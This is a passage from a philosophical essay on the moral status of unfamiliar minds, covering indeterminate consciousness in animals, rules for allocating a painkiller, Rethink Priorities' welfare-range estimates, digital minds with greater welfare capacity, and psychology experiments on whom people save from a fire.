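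Birch replies that N is how F occurs in humans, so the two are not rivals in the way that poverty and guns are. We can explain why people remember what they consciously see by describing how the workspace is connected to memory, or how the relevant neurons are connected. Both explanations work, just as we can explain a clock's accuracy by describing its regulator in general terms or its pendulum in particular.

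To separate F from N, we would need a successful prediction about a creature that has only F, such as that a crow will remember what it consciously saw. But we can count that prediction as successful only if we already assume that the crow was conscious. Someone might reply that we can describe the crow's success without the word "conscious", and that if F is linked to memory in crows as well as in people, it supports a more general explanation than N does. This gives scientists a reason to be interested in F, but it is less clear that it makes F what we have been referring to all along.

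Schwitzgebel is more optimistic. In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, he holds that one obvious property stands out when we think about examples of conscious states, and that we are asking about this property when we ask whether an alien or an earthworm feels anything. Papineau could agree that something stands out and still ask whether it is F or N, which always occur together in the examples. If it is a property of feeling beyond both, type-B materialism is false.

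### One dose of painkiller

Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller for two injured animals, a rat and a crow. The rat has both F and N, so it is determinately conscious, but the crow has only F. If Birch is right, there may be no fact about which animal deserves the dose, but the vet still has to act. Birch considers four rules that would let her decide. He calls them blocking principles because they stop the indeterminacy from spreading to her decision.

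**Permission.** The first principle adapts an idea from the philosopher Robert Williams, who holds that we may do anything that is not determinately wrong. The vet may treat the crow as conscious and give the dose to whichever animal is in more pain, or treat it as unconscious and give the dose to the rat. But she has to be consistent, so if she treats the crow as conscious because it has F, she must also treat an octopus or a robot with F as conscious. Birch finds it deeply uncomfortable that so much would depend on an arbitrary first choice. Two vets who agreed about all the facts could treat birds in opposite ways for their whole careers without either making a mistake.

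**Equal treatment.** Under the second principle, the vet must treat the crow as conscious in every respect whenever it might suffer. She gives the dose to whichever animal is in more pain, and if their pain is equal, she can toss a coin. Birch objects that this ignores the difference between determinate and indeterminate obligations. If we could save only one of two beings from torture, and only one was determinately conscious, it seems plausible that we should save that one.

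The third principle, **absolute priority**, also requires the vet to treat the crow as conscious, but it always puts the interests of determinately conscious animals first. The rat gets the painkiller even if it has only a slight sprain and the crow has a shattered wing. The crow gets it only if no determinately conscious animal needs it.

The fourth principle gives the rat's pain more weight than the crow's, but a severe enough pain in the crow can outweigh it. The vet therefore needs a number to multiply the rat's pain by, and Birch sees no non-arbitrary way to choose one.

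The table shows which animal gets the dose in two invented cases. The numbers are how bad each animal's pain is if we treat both as conscious. The multiplier for the fourth principle is 2.

| Rule | Crow's pain 5, rat's pain 3 | Crow's pain 10, rat's pain 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, if the vet treats crows as conscious | Crow | Crow |
| Permission, if she treats crows as unconscious | Rat | Rat |
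| Equal treatment | Crow | Crow |
| Absolute priority | Rat | Rat |
| Extra weight | Rat | Crow |

The last three principles resemble precautions people take when they are unsure whether an animal is conscious, but the vet is not missing any information about the crow.

### The reflective bird

Birch then imagines that a species of bird evolves the human ability to think about ethics and its own mind. One of these birds forms a concept of consciousness by attending to its own experiences, as we do. In its brain, a different mechanism, N\*, realises F. The bird's concept is indeterminate between F and N\*, and humans have F but not N\*.

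Under the first principle, the bird may treat every human as unconscious, as long as it does so consistently. If pigeons have N\*, the third requires it to relieve a pigeon's slight discomfort before a human's agony. Under the fourth, it gives human pain less weight. The bird makes no factual mistake, and it follows the same reasoning that would allow us to discount its pain. Only the second principle requires it to treat us as it treats other birds.

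This does not immediately refute the other principles, since a rule can be right even if we would dislike being disadvantaged by it. Parents may put their own children first, for example, and each accepts that other parents will do the same. But they can do so without thinking that other children's pain matters less in itself. The third and fourth principles seem to imply roughly that the crow's pain matters less in itself, and the crow's versions imply the same about ours. It is hard to believe that a pain's importance depends on the species of whoever is judging it.

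The second principle therefore seems the best of the four. Birch's objection to it is strongest in cases of mild indeterminacy, where an animal with a partly formed version of N might lack something important that the rat has. But in the choice between the rat and the crow, the rat's consciousness is determinate and the crow's indeterminate only because the rat has N. Giving extra weight to determinacy then means favoring our own kind of neural mechanism, and the case of the reflective bird shows that this is a poor reason to choose the rat.

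### Questions with unimportant answers

Derek Parfit imagined studying an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles after an injury. He found it incredible that, even if we knew everything about its behaviour and nervous system, the choice between calling it unconscious and calling it in great pain could be merely verbal. Geoffrey Lee argues that materialists should accept something close to what Parfit found incredible. He claims that the answer might tell us very little, not that there is no answer.

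Suppose human consciousness consists in neurons firing together 40 times a second in a way that combines information from different parts of the brain. Suppose also that some aliens combine information just as well, but have no neurons and nothing else that fires. If "conscious" refers to the human mechanism, the aliens are not conscious. But they have something that plays a similar role in their lives, and it may be just as significant as consciousness is in ours. Lee calls such beings quasi-conscious, and he calls the view that they can exist deflationary pluralism.

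He also imagines a community whose word "conscious" has a slightly narrower meaning than ours, so that lobsters only just count as conscious by our standard and only just fail to by theirs. Both communities agree that boiling lobsters alive is wrong if lobsters feel conscious pain, but only we conclude that it is wrong. Common sense suggests that the other community has overlooked something. On one version of deflationary pluralism, it hasn't, because its meaning of "conscious" is as good as ours.

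Lee's argument depends on reductive materialism, the view that consciousness is a complex property that we could in principle define in physical or functional terms. If this view is right, introspection does not reveal the nature of consciousness. A scientist who had no experiences but knew all the physical facts would understand it better than we do, and so could better judge how special it is. Lee doubts that this scientist would find anything that made humans stand out from the aliens. The scientist could also describe the human brain at many levels of abstraction. More abstract descriptions cover more kinds of creature but contain less information, and Lee doubts that any one level is uniquely important.

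The philosopher John Hawthorne objects to this way of judging importance. Truth may also have a complex definition, and changing that definition slightly would give us a different property, truth\*. A man who wonders whether his hair is on fire cares whether it is true, not whether it is true\*, even if an outside observer might see little reason to prefer one property to the other. Lee replies that we would have to examine each concept separately, and he asks how introspection could reveal the importance of something without revealing its nature.

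The scientist, having never felt pain, also seems a poor judge of why it is bad. Lee measures significance mainly by how much a property helps to explain, and he admits that this may not be what people have in mind when they call consciousness special. He leaves the moral importance of consciousness for other work, but he does say that we ordinarily think a zombie's "pain" is not bad because it is nothing like real pain. If the crow's state turned out to differ from the rat's only in the cells that produce it, we would lose that reason for treating the two so differently.

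### If consciousness is an illusion

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. According to illusionists, introspection misrepresents ordinary brain states as having a special felt quality. On this view, the question about the crow has a definite answer, because neither crows nor humans are phenomenally conscious.

François Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, asks what would make pain bad if illusionism were true. He describes a man, Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect on him. His hour of pain seems terrible because of how it feels. Zombie Piotr goes through the same physical states every night but feels nothing. If illusionists are right, all actual pain is like Zombie Piotr's.

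Kammerer sees three ways for an illusionist to respond:

- The nihilist response is that only conscious experience could make anything good or bad, so nothing is.
- The moderate response is that felt pain would be bad if it existed, and that actual pain is bad for some other reason, such as the frustrated desire for it to stop.
- The conservative response is that the feeling would never have been what made pain bad.

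Kammerer tests the conservative response with a third man, Andrei, who feels perfect bliss every night while his brain and body do exactly what Piotr's do. If all that matters is a physical state of wanting the pain to stop, Andrei's nights are as bad as Piotr's. Kammerer, an illusionist himself, finds this very hard to accept. He leans towards the moderate response, which probably means that pain is less bad than we thought.

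On the moderate response, the moral difference between a human's pain and the state of a creature we now consider unconscious would shrink because our own pain turned out to matter less, not because we had discovered anything about the creature. This might not change our decisions. If only pains and pleasures mattered, lowering the value of all of them by the same proportion would leave every comparison the same.

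Illusionists also have to explain how they know that pain is bad, since they can't rely on introspection. Kammerer is attracted to the idea that we learn this through empathy, but he notes that people can feel empathy for inanimate objects. Empathy would be an even less reliable guide to a creature whose distress we cannot recognise.

Illusionism does not really escape the problem of F and N. Illusionists still need a term for the brain states we mistake for conscious experiences, and Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, thinks it could be just as indeterminate whether a crow has such states.

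### Another theory of mind

Dualists, who think that consciousness is something over and above the physical, can say that "conscious" refers to it because it fits our natural beliefs about consciousness. Whether a crow is conscious would then have a definite answer, but dualism would not help us find it, and most materialists think dualism is hard to reconcile with science. Birch rightly says that the troubling consequences of type-B materialism do not show that it is false, though they may give us a reason to hope so.

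A materialist could also return to Lewis's idea that we understand experiences by their roles. N would then be only one way of realising consciousness. But Birch points out that a follower of Lewis might think "conscious" could mean either the role or whatever realises it in humans, and we would still have to choose which meaning to use in ethics.

Kammerer reports a related view from Leonard Dung, who suggests that our concept of consciousness comes with beliefs about what consciousness does and the belief that it is not widely indeterminate. Together, these are supposed to identify a single property. The beliefs about what consciousness does could favour F, if they are detailed enough. The belief that consciousness is not widely indeterminate does not seem to help much. Similarly, the negotiators of the treaty surely assumed that the river had one channel, but that does not settle which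 channel is the border.

### Another basis for moral status

Kammerer draws the more radical conclusion that consciousness probably lacks the special moral importance people give it. For it to have that importance, he thinks, there would have to be a fact in most cases about which beings are conscious, and there probably isn't. He compares his view to rejecting sexism, since we can deny that being male gives anyone special rights without denying that men have rights. Similarly, a conscious pain could matter a great deal without mattering much more than a very similar nonconscious state.

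We could then base moral status on desires, whether neurons or hydraulic sacs produce them. But it can also be unclear what counts as a desire, for example whether a thermostat or a company has any. And frustrated desires may seem bad to us largely because of how they feel. If introspection is an unreliable guide to why pain matters, it is probably unreliable about why desires matter too. Andrew Lee would reject this approach, since he thinks only conscious beings are welfare subjects.

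A type-B materialist has the less drastic option of asking directly whether F or N matters morally. If "conscious" has two candidate meanings, so does the higher priority principle. On one reading, interests get higher priority if they register in states with F, and on the other, only if those states also have N. These two moral rules conflict about the crow. Even if the meaning of "conscious" doesn't settle which rule to use, we can have moral reasons to prefer one. The case of the reflective bird gives us a reason to reject the rule based on N, because that rule makes the importance of suffering depend on having a brain mechanism like ours.

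A type-B materialist does not believe in a further fact about feeling that F and N leave out. Some readers may think that F and N change the subject, because we wanted to give priority to beings that feel things, not to beings whose brains broadcast information. Those readers have a reason to doubt type-B materialism.

Choosing F would not remove all the indeterminacy. Carruthers is mainly concerned with the choice between having a global workspace of any kind and having one organised like a human's, which are both functional properties. Birch thinks Shea's test may be more useful here. We could look for the property with just enough detail to explain how consciousness is connected to memory and imagination.

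The Copernican argument that Pober and Schwitzgebel make about extraterrestrials depends on the same choice. A type-B materialist would ask whether Schwitzgebel's imaginary consciousness detector responds to N or F. If it responds to N, it would be unsurprising if only humans passed, because N is defined as the human mechanism. The argument is more interesting if the detector responds to F, but then the main question about chemistry is which materials can implement F.

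### Whether indeterminate status is weaker status

A crow's interests get the full extra priority if "conscious" refers to F and none of it if "conscious" refers to N. So indeterminate status doesn't mean partial status, with a crow's pain counting for about half as much as a rat's. Similarly, the people in the valley are full citizens of one country on either reading of the treaty, not half citizens of each.

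Indeterminate status also differs from a 50% chance of full status. If there were a fact about whether the crow was conscious, we might give its pain less weight because we were uncertain, until we learned more. If the matter is indeterminate, there is no such fact to assign a 50% probability to. Someone could still give indeterminate cases less weight, as the fourth principle requires, but this would be a separate moral decision that needs its own defence.

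If we ranked creatures by how many possible meanings of "conscious" apply to them, the ranking would depend on which meanings we listed. An octopus has neurons and the Martian does not, so if "conscious" could also mean having F in a brain made of neurons, the octopus would fit more of the meanings than the Martian. Status would then weaken steadily as creatures became less like us. But we could add as many meanings as we liked that mention features of our own brains, and the reflective bird could make its own list that placed humans near the bottom.

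## What is good or bad for an unfamiliar mind, and how much it counts

Once we accept that an octopus or a crow has moral status, we still have to work out how to treat it. That depends on what is good or bad for the animal, and on how much a harm to it weighs against a harm to a human. A mind's differences from ours can affect both.

### Harms that humans cannot undergo

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, a conscious computer emulation based on scans of thousands of human brains. The company deceives her, erases her memories, and makes her afraid whenever she has thoughts it does not want. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company wrongs her and say the list may be incomplete. Emma's mind started from human brains, but a very unusual process has shaped it since. She may be immune to some things that harm us,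 and she may also be vulnerable to alien harms, which we cannot undergo or imagine undergoing.

Their argument extends Nagel's point about bats. If a bat can have sensations radically unlike ours, some beings could also have forms of suffering and happiness that we can't have. This makes alien harms possible but doesn't show that they are common, because an unfamiliar sensation need not be bad in an unfamiliar way. If noise drowned out a bat's echoes, the bat might feel much the same frustration as a person groping through fog. People who couldn't hear the noise would miss the harm whether or not the frustration was like their own.

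Bradley and Saad mention alien benefits only briefly, but these could matter a great deal. A being that we kept safe and comfortable by human standards might, without our knowing, be missing the best things its life could contain.

Precautions based on human suffering may fail for such a being. The company could try to keep Emma out of the brain states that accompany pain in humans, but for much of her training she would be in states well outside the normal human range. Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone could then reliably prevent her from suffering.

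We could also mistake a benefit for a harm. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious machine that Schwitzgebel and Garza imagined, whose deepest wish is to plunge into the sun and send back data as it dissolves. Stopping it would frustrate that wish. Building such a machine could still be wrong, since its makers may have given it no chance to reflect on its values and change them. But once it exists, how we would feel about falling into the sun is a poor guide to what is good for it.

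### Letting the animal choose

We can sometimes find out what matters to animals without imagining their experience. The simplest method is to offer them a choice. In 1965 a committee advising the British government recommended against using fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages, because it seemed uncomfortable. But when Hughes and Black gave hens a choice of floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire.

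A choice shows which option an animal prefers but not how strongly. Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by making the animal work for what it wants. In 2001 Georgia Mason and her colleagues let farmed mink push doors weighted by different amounts to reach additions to their cages, including toys, a raised platform and a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. Researchers can also compare the effort an animal makes for something with the effort it makes for food, which gives a rough idea of how important the thing is to it.

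These tests have limits even for familiar species. Choosing the better of two bad cages does not show that an animal is content in either. Habit also affects what animals choose. When Marian Dawkins let hens from battery cages choose between a cage and an outdoor run, they chose the cage at first and the run later. Animals may also want things that are bad for them, as when a dog drinks antifreeze because it tastes sweet.

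The problems with preference tests get worse the less we know about a creature. We can only offer it things we have thought of, so a test is unlikely to reveal a benefit unlike any we know. If a harm comes long after the choice, the creature may not connect the two. It may also be unable to do the task, which would look the same as not caring.

Effort is an even worse guide when we compare species. A mink may push a one-kilogram door to reach its pool, but that doesn't show it wants the pool more than a bee wants sugar. Measuring effort as a share of the most each animal can do doesn't solve the problem, because a creature whose feelings were all faint might still use all its strength to escape the worst of them.

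### Estimating how much an animal can feel

The philosopher Bob Fischer led a project at Rethink Priorities to estimate the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species relative to that of humans. A welfare range is the difference between an animal's best and worst possible states. His team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The estimates therefore mainly concern how intense an animal's feelings can be.

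Rethink Priorities uses an invented example to show how a welfare range is applied. Human welfare runs from −50 to 50, and a chicken's range is a tenth as wide, from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage might be half as badly off as she could be, and a hen in a cage-free system a quarter as badly off. Moving a hen out of the cage and into the cage-free system would then raise her welfare from −2.5 to −1.25. That gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the distance between a neutral human life, at 0, and one in full health, at 50. If hens could suffer much more than they could enjoy, with a range from −9 to 1, their range would be just as wide, but the same reform would produce a gain of 4.5%.

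Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might vary with it. They chose signs of complex concepts, complex decisions and rich emotions, on the theory that pleasure and pain evolved to help animals learn and choose. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 such traits. It notes that there is rarely evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least-known traits are emotional ones, which is a problem for a project about feelings.

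Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the calculation. Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait, and a program used their judgements to simulate the species' traits 10,000 times. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others, and a trait nobody had studied counted as absent. The program then compared each animal's total with the human total, on the assumption that humans have every trait on the list.

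No obvious formula turns these totals into a welfare range, so the team gave equal weight to eight models. In the simplest, an animal with half the human total has half the human range. Another cubes the totals, which gives the same animal an eighth of the human range. A third divides the traits linked to feeling by the traits linked to thinking, so a simpler mind can score higher. The team also tried adding a ninth model, in which an animal's range is proportional to its number of neurons.

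The team then made two adjustments. The first was for the speed of experience, because an animal that can see flicker in a light that looks steady to us may fit more experience into each second. The team gave a 70% chance that this speed differs between species in ways that matter, and a 40% chance that flicker is a rough guide to it, so it gave the adjustment a weight of 28%. The second adjustment multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. These are the 2023 results for eight of the species, rounded, with the human range set at 1. The interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the simulated results.

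| Species | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopuses | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
| Carp | 0.09 | 0 to 0.57 |
| Bees | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |
| Salmon | 0.06 | 0 to 0.51 |
| Shrimp | 0.03 | 0 to 1.15 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.01 | 0 to 0.20 |

The intervals matter more than the medians. The octopus's interval runs from less than 1% of the human range to almost one and a half times it, and doesn't account for doubts about the method as a whole. Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders. It thinks it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, as its results suggest, but it had no principled way to change this, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is more confident in a looser claim, giving a 65% chance that the ranges of humans and the vertebrates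 it studied are within a factor of ten of each other.

*Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* summarises the estimate for bees as "14 bees = 1 human". Rethink Priorities rejects this reading because a welfare range describes how good or bad an animal can feel at a given moment, not the value of its life. For example, an animal that has half the human welfare range and lives for 10 years would have a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

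The project's results appeared in 2024 as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which describes them as tentative. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is the same, but the book uses a different mix of models. It gives 60% of the weight to counting traits, 30% to a model based on the nervous system, and 10% to the assumption that every species has the same range. Its mean estimate is 0.44 for pigs, compared with 0.48 in Duffy's calculation, and 0.24 for carp, compared with 0.18. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in either set of figures.

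### How many octopuses equal one human

To see how much depends on the model, suppose a rescuer can relieve either one human or a group of octopuses, and the pain takes up the same share of each individual's range. Duffy's mean estimate of the probability that octopuses are sentient is 0.78. The middle row uses a range of 0.25, which gives a result close to the published median.

| Model of the octopus's range | Range if sentient | Range times 0.78 | Octopuses that equal one human |
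|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a human's | 1 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| A quarter of a human's | 0.25 | 0.195 | 5 |
| Proportional to neurons | 0.0054 | 0.0042 | About 240 |

Lowering the probability of sentience to 0.44, near the bottom of Duffy's interval, raises the answer in the middle row from 5 to 9. Switching from the first model to the last multiplies the answer by about 185. People who argue about whether octopuses are sentient may therefore be arguing about the number that affects the answer less.

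The neuron model is hard to defend as it stands. About four fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious. The model also counts the neurons in an octopus's arms, which may contribute nothing to its pain. But rejecting this model doesn't show that any of the others is right.

Combining the models hides much of the disagreement. When Duffy added the neuron model with a weight of one ninth, the octopus's median fell only from 0.271 to 0.238. The result of averaging can also depend on the unit. If we leave sentience aside and are evenly split between the first and last rows, the octopus's range averages about 0.5 in human units, so two octopuses equal one human. In octopus units, the human's range is either 1 or 185, which averages 93, so 93 octopuses equal one human, even though our beliefs about octopuses are the same. One reason to prefer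 human units is that our own pain is the only pain whose intensity we know directly, but that is weak support for choosing between results that differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

### Many levels of pain, or worse pain

*The acuity problem*, a recent essay, questions whether complex abilities are evidence of intense feelings. It describes Loïc, an imaginary man who can feel excruciating agony and the slight discomfort of a room that is a bit too warm, but nothing in between. His range is as wide as anyone's, but it contains very few levels of feeling. Another creature might distinguish trillions of levels of pain and never feel anything worse than a pinprick.

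The essay argues that most of the traits researchers use are evidence about how many levels of pain an animal can feel. If an ant has only two levels, with starving at level 2 and both mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level 1, it may risk drowning to get a leaf when it is only slightly hungry. Evolution could solve this by adding a level between the two for the fear of drowning, or by moving starving up to a new level 3 and using level 2 for the fear of drowning. Both changes would help the ant choose well, but only the second would make it capable of worse pain.

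One reply is that needlessly intense pain would handicap a simple animal. An ant in agony from hunger might forget to drink. But as the essay points out, starvation is an emergency that should override most other problems, and pain that is too weak may be more dangerous than pain that is too strong. The essay also argues that there is no reason to assume agony takes more energy to produce than mild discomfort.

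If cleverness is a poor guide to how intense pain is, an insect's simplicity is weak evidence that its pain is mild and no evidence that it is severe. This is a serious objection to precise estimates of intensity, whether high or low.

### Whether the comparison means anything

The philosopher Heather Browning asks how someone in charge of animals should choose between improving the welfare of one lion and that of ten lungfish. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, she argues that the data allow more than one answer. If a stress hormone doubles in the lion and rises by a tenth in each lungfish, the lion may feel much worse, or the hormone may respond more strongly in lions. Taking more measurements of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

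There could still be a fact about which animal feels worse, even though their feelings are hard to compare. The same difficulty arises between two humans who both rate their pain as seven out of ten, yet hardly anyone doubts that a woman with kidney stones is worse off than a man with an itchy nose. We make such judgements by analogy, and Browning considers methods based on assumptions of similarity. Like the argument from analogy for consciousness, these methods weaken as creatures become less alike. A comparison between very different minds could therefore have a true answer that we can estimate only within wide limits.

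The list of traits may also favour animals like us. Because humans are assumed to have every trait on it, an ability that humans lack cannot raise an animal's score. If an octopus felt an intense pleasure that humans cannot feel, that pleasure would add nothing to its score. Counting unstudied traits as absent also lowers the scores of animals that scientists have neglected, which tend to be the ones least like us.

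Other critics think the project is biased in the opposite direction. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* identifies four decisions that each raised the estimates for animals, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, though it does not argue that any of them was wrong. One reply to it is a request for positive reasons to think that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans, or that neuron counts track intensity. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer considers a finding that chickens and humans can have about the same welfare at any given time, and thinks that the surprising result alone would not be a good reason to reject the project's assumptions.

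He is right that a surprising result isn't necessarily wrong, particularly when few of us have reliable intuitions about how a chicken feels. However, the result depends heavily on hedonism, which counts friendship, knowledge and long-term plans only for the feelings they produce, and humans seem to have far more of these things than chickens do. Rethink Priorities estimates that giving up hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain are important on most other theories too.

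### Beings with more to gain and lose

Other minds might be capable of more welfare than humans are. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If we always had to maximize total welfare, we would have to give the monster everything, including our lives. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Parfit replied that we cannot imagine, even dimly, a life so much more worth living than our own, so we should not put much trust in our reaction to the case.

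We might accept Parfit's point about our reactions and still think such a life is possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe less mysterious ways to exceed human welfare. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain and so have more experience in each hour. It might need fewer resources, or have pleasures that are more intense and do not fade with repetition. These advantages multiply, so a being ten times as fast as a human, with feelings five times as strong, would get fifty times as much welfare from an hour of bliss.

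Speed may already make a difference among animals. Lit Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* notes that some brains perform more basic operations in a given time than others, and raises the question of whether they can also experience more welfare in that time. We could at least measure a digital mind's speed, but it would be much harder to show that its feelings were five times as strong as ours. Fischer and Sebo, in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, still think welfare comparisons between beings of different substrates are potentially tractable.

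A greater capacity for welfare need not mean a higher moral status. We don't think an exuberant person has a higher status than a placid one, for example. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish beings that can gain more welfare than humans from beings whose interests would count for more than ours even if they were no larger. Singer's principle of equal consideration covers the first kind, because it gives more weight to a bigger interest whoever has it. Accepting the second kind would require ranking beings by moral status, and it is hard to see what would justify that.

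Rights also limit what a greater capacity can justify. Bradley and Saad argue that a thief cannot repair the wrong done to the victim by giving a stranger a generous gift. Likewise, the monster's enormous pleasure would not cancel the wrong done to the people it ate. A utilitarian could answer that this just restates the intuition the case was supposed to test. But many people are more confident that it is wrong to kill one person to delight another than they are in any theory about total welfare.

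A right not to be killed does not settle whom we should help when we cannot help everyone. A being that could live for thousands of years and enjoy goods that we cannot would have more to lose by dying than a human, just as a human has more to lose than a rabbit. That seems to be some reason to save it first. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could still refuse to keep giving such a being luxuries, because it is already better off than anyone else.

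That refusal would not apply to a being that could suffer a thousand times as intensely as a human, because in agony it would be the worst off of all. It would still be wrong to torture a child to relieve it. But if we had only one dose of painkiller, the being should get it before a human with a broken leg, for the same reason that the human should get it before someone with a sprained ankle.

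## How strangeness sways human judgement, and whether standing depends on relationships

A rescuer with one dose of painkiller might give it to a human simply because humans are familiar, even if an unfamiliar creature nearby is in worse pain. Psychologists can look for this preference by inventing creatures and changing one feature at a time.

### Whom to save from the fire

*Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* (Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults, who read about pairs of alien species on a distant planet. In the second and third experiments, the species in each pair differed in only one way. For example, both could see, but only one could tell very similar shades of red apart. When a fire broke out, scientists could save either ten aliens that had the feature or a group that lacked it, and the other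 group would die. Participants also rated how conscious each species was, from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined.

Each choice set the numbers for the next participant. The first person in a chain chose between saving ten aliens with the feature and ten without it. If that person saved the aliens with the feature, the next person chose between ten with it and eleven without it. If the second person saved the eleven, the third was back to ten against ten. Over a long chain, the number of aliens without the feature should hover around the point where people are evenly split. Mazor and colleagues treat the average of that number as how many aliens without the feature people consider equal to ten with it.

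These are the results of the second experiment, in which 212 people formed two chains.

| Feature | Aliens without it that equalled ten with it |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar shades apart | 16.20 |
| Links a flash of light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
| Wipes off dirt that it sees on its face in a mirror | 12.57 |
| Has DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.18 |
| Has eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.08 |
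| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.89 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.07 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.72 |

A third, preregistered experiment with 390 people gave similar results. Every feature except hiding and number of limbs made people more willing to save the aliens that had it.

Numbers just above 10 may reflect only tie-breaking. If everyone saved the larger group and used blood colour only to break ties, the number of yellow-blooded aliens would alternate between 10 and 11 and average 10.5, although nobody would give up an extra life for red blood. The actual result for blood colour is not much higher than 10.5, but tie-breaking can't explain the results for DNA or vision.

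The effect of colour vision is surprisingly large, since few of us think that a colour-blind man's life matters less. Participants may have taken sharp vision as a sign of richer experience in general. Self-awareness mattered less than a follower of Kant might expect. Mirror self-recognition did more than any other feature to make a species seem conscious, but it increased participants' willingness to save the species less than colour vision did. Aliens that hid after a theft also seemed more conscious, but participants were no more willing to save them, perhaps because hiding looked sly.

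### Red blood and equal consciousness

Humanlike biology raised both the aliens' consciousness ratings and their chance of rescue. People who saved the aliens with humanlike DNA rated them as more conscious than the other aliens, while people who saved the other aliens saw no difference in consciousness between the groups.

One explanation is that people take humanlike biology as a sign of consciousness and choose accordingly. But a third factor, such as a religious conviction, might lead someone both to favour humanlike beings and to think they are more conscious. People might also choose first and then adjust their ratings to fit, to avoid thinking they had abandoned the more conscious group.

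Mazor and colleagues tested the first explanation, that red blood mattered because it suggested consciousness, in a preregistered study of another 502 people. This time the fire trapped ten red-blooded aliens, ten yellow-blooded ones and eleven green-blooded ones. Half the participants read that all three species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. The other half read only that all three species' blood was the same temperature. If the explanation was right, fewer people in the first half should have saved the red-blooded aliens. But 29 of 251 did, compared with 23 of 251 in the other half.

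Mazor and colleagues write in their abstract that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why people value humanlike biology. This test doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because so few people saved the red-blooded group that the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Of the 502 people, 445 put numbers first and saved the eleven green-blooded aliens. Of the 57 who saved a smaller group, 52 chose the one with red blood like ours.

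### Speciesism and mind perception

Mazor and colleagues cite two psychological studies of speciesism. In 2021, Wilks, Caviola and others found that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do, so some of the adult preference is probably learned. In 2016, Piazza and Loughnan found that people were less willing to eat an animal or an alien after reading that it was intelligent, but they gave this information less weight when they already ate the animal.

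The second study belongs to research on mind perception, the way people attribute mental states to other beings. Some psychologists think that mind perception underlies all moral judgement, but newer work suggests that other factors matter too. In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) questioned 1,493 people about many kinds of entity. Participants' answers linked consciousness strongly with moral status, but participants also granted status to some entities they considered unconscious and denied it to some they considered conscious. They fell into groups with different patterns of judgement, and their backgrounds helped to predict their group.

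People's beliefs about a being's feelings can still change how they treat it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) gave 2,702 people short descriptions of an AI system. Calling the system sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than calling it autonomous did, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

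### Bias or evidence

If moral status depends on a being's own properties, some of these preferences are mistakes. The participants seem to have treated the number of limbs as Bentham treated the number of legs, as irrelevant. Blood colour is a clearer case of bias. Among people who had read that all the aliens were equally conscious, 29 of the 33 who saved one of the two groups of ten chose the red-blooded one. Unless they disbelieved what they had read, they could not have been using blood colour as evidence of consciousness. (Octopus blood, incidentally, is blue.)

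The preference for humanlike DNA is harder to judge, because some philosophers and scientists think that our biology is relevant to whether a being is conscious. Someone who wanted to save as many conscious lives as possible would treat 12.18 aliens without our DNA bases as equal to ten with them if those without were about 82% as likely to be conscious (74% versus 90%, for example). That is a big gap for two species that otherwise hardly differ. The Copernican argument about chemistry would make the gap much smaller, and even Seth's biological naturalism doesn't require our chemistry. So some of the preference may be reasonable, but probably not all of it. Mazor and colleagues could learn more by repeating their test of equal consciousness with DNA in place of blood.

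Experts can be biased too, and better science won't necessarily correct this. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor (2026) warns that researchers often cannot test claims about experience in other beings, even though those claims have serious moral consequences. The field may therefore produce theories that justify what people already do. For instance, people in a country that eats a lot of fish have a motive to welcome the theory that pain requires a neocortex, which fish lack. People who love animals have motives too. Such motives don't make a theory false, but they are a reason to check whether its supporters would accept evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion.

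### Deciding first and finding reasons afterwards

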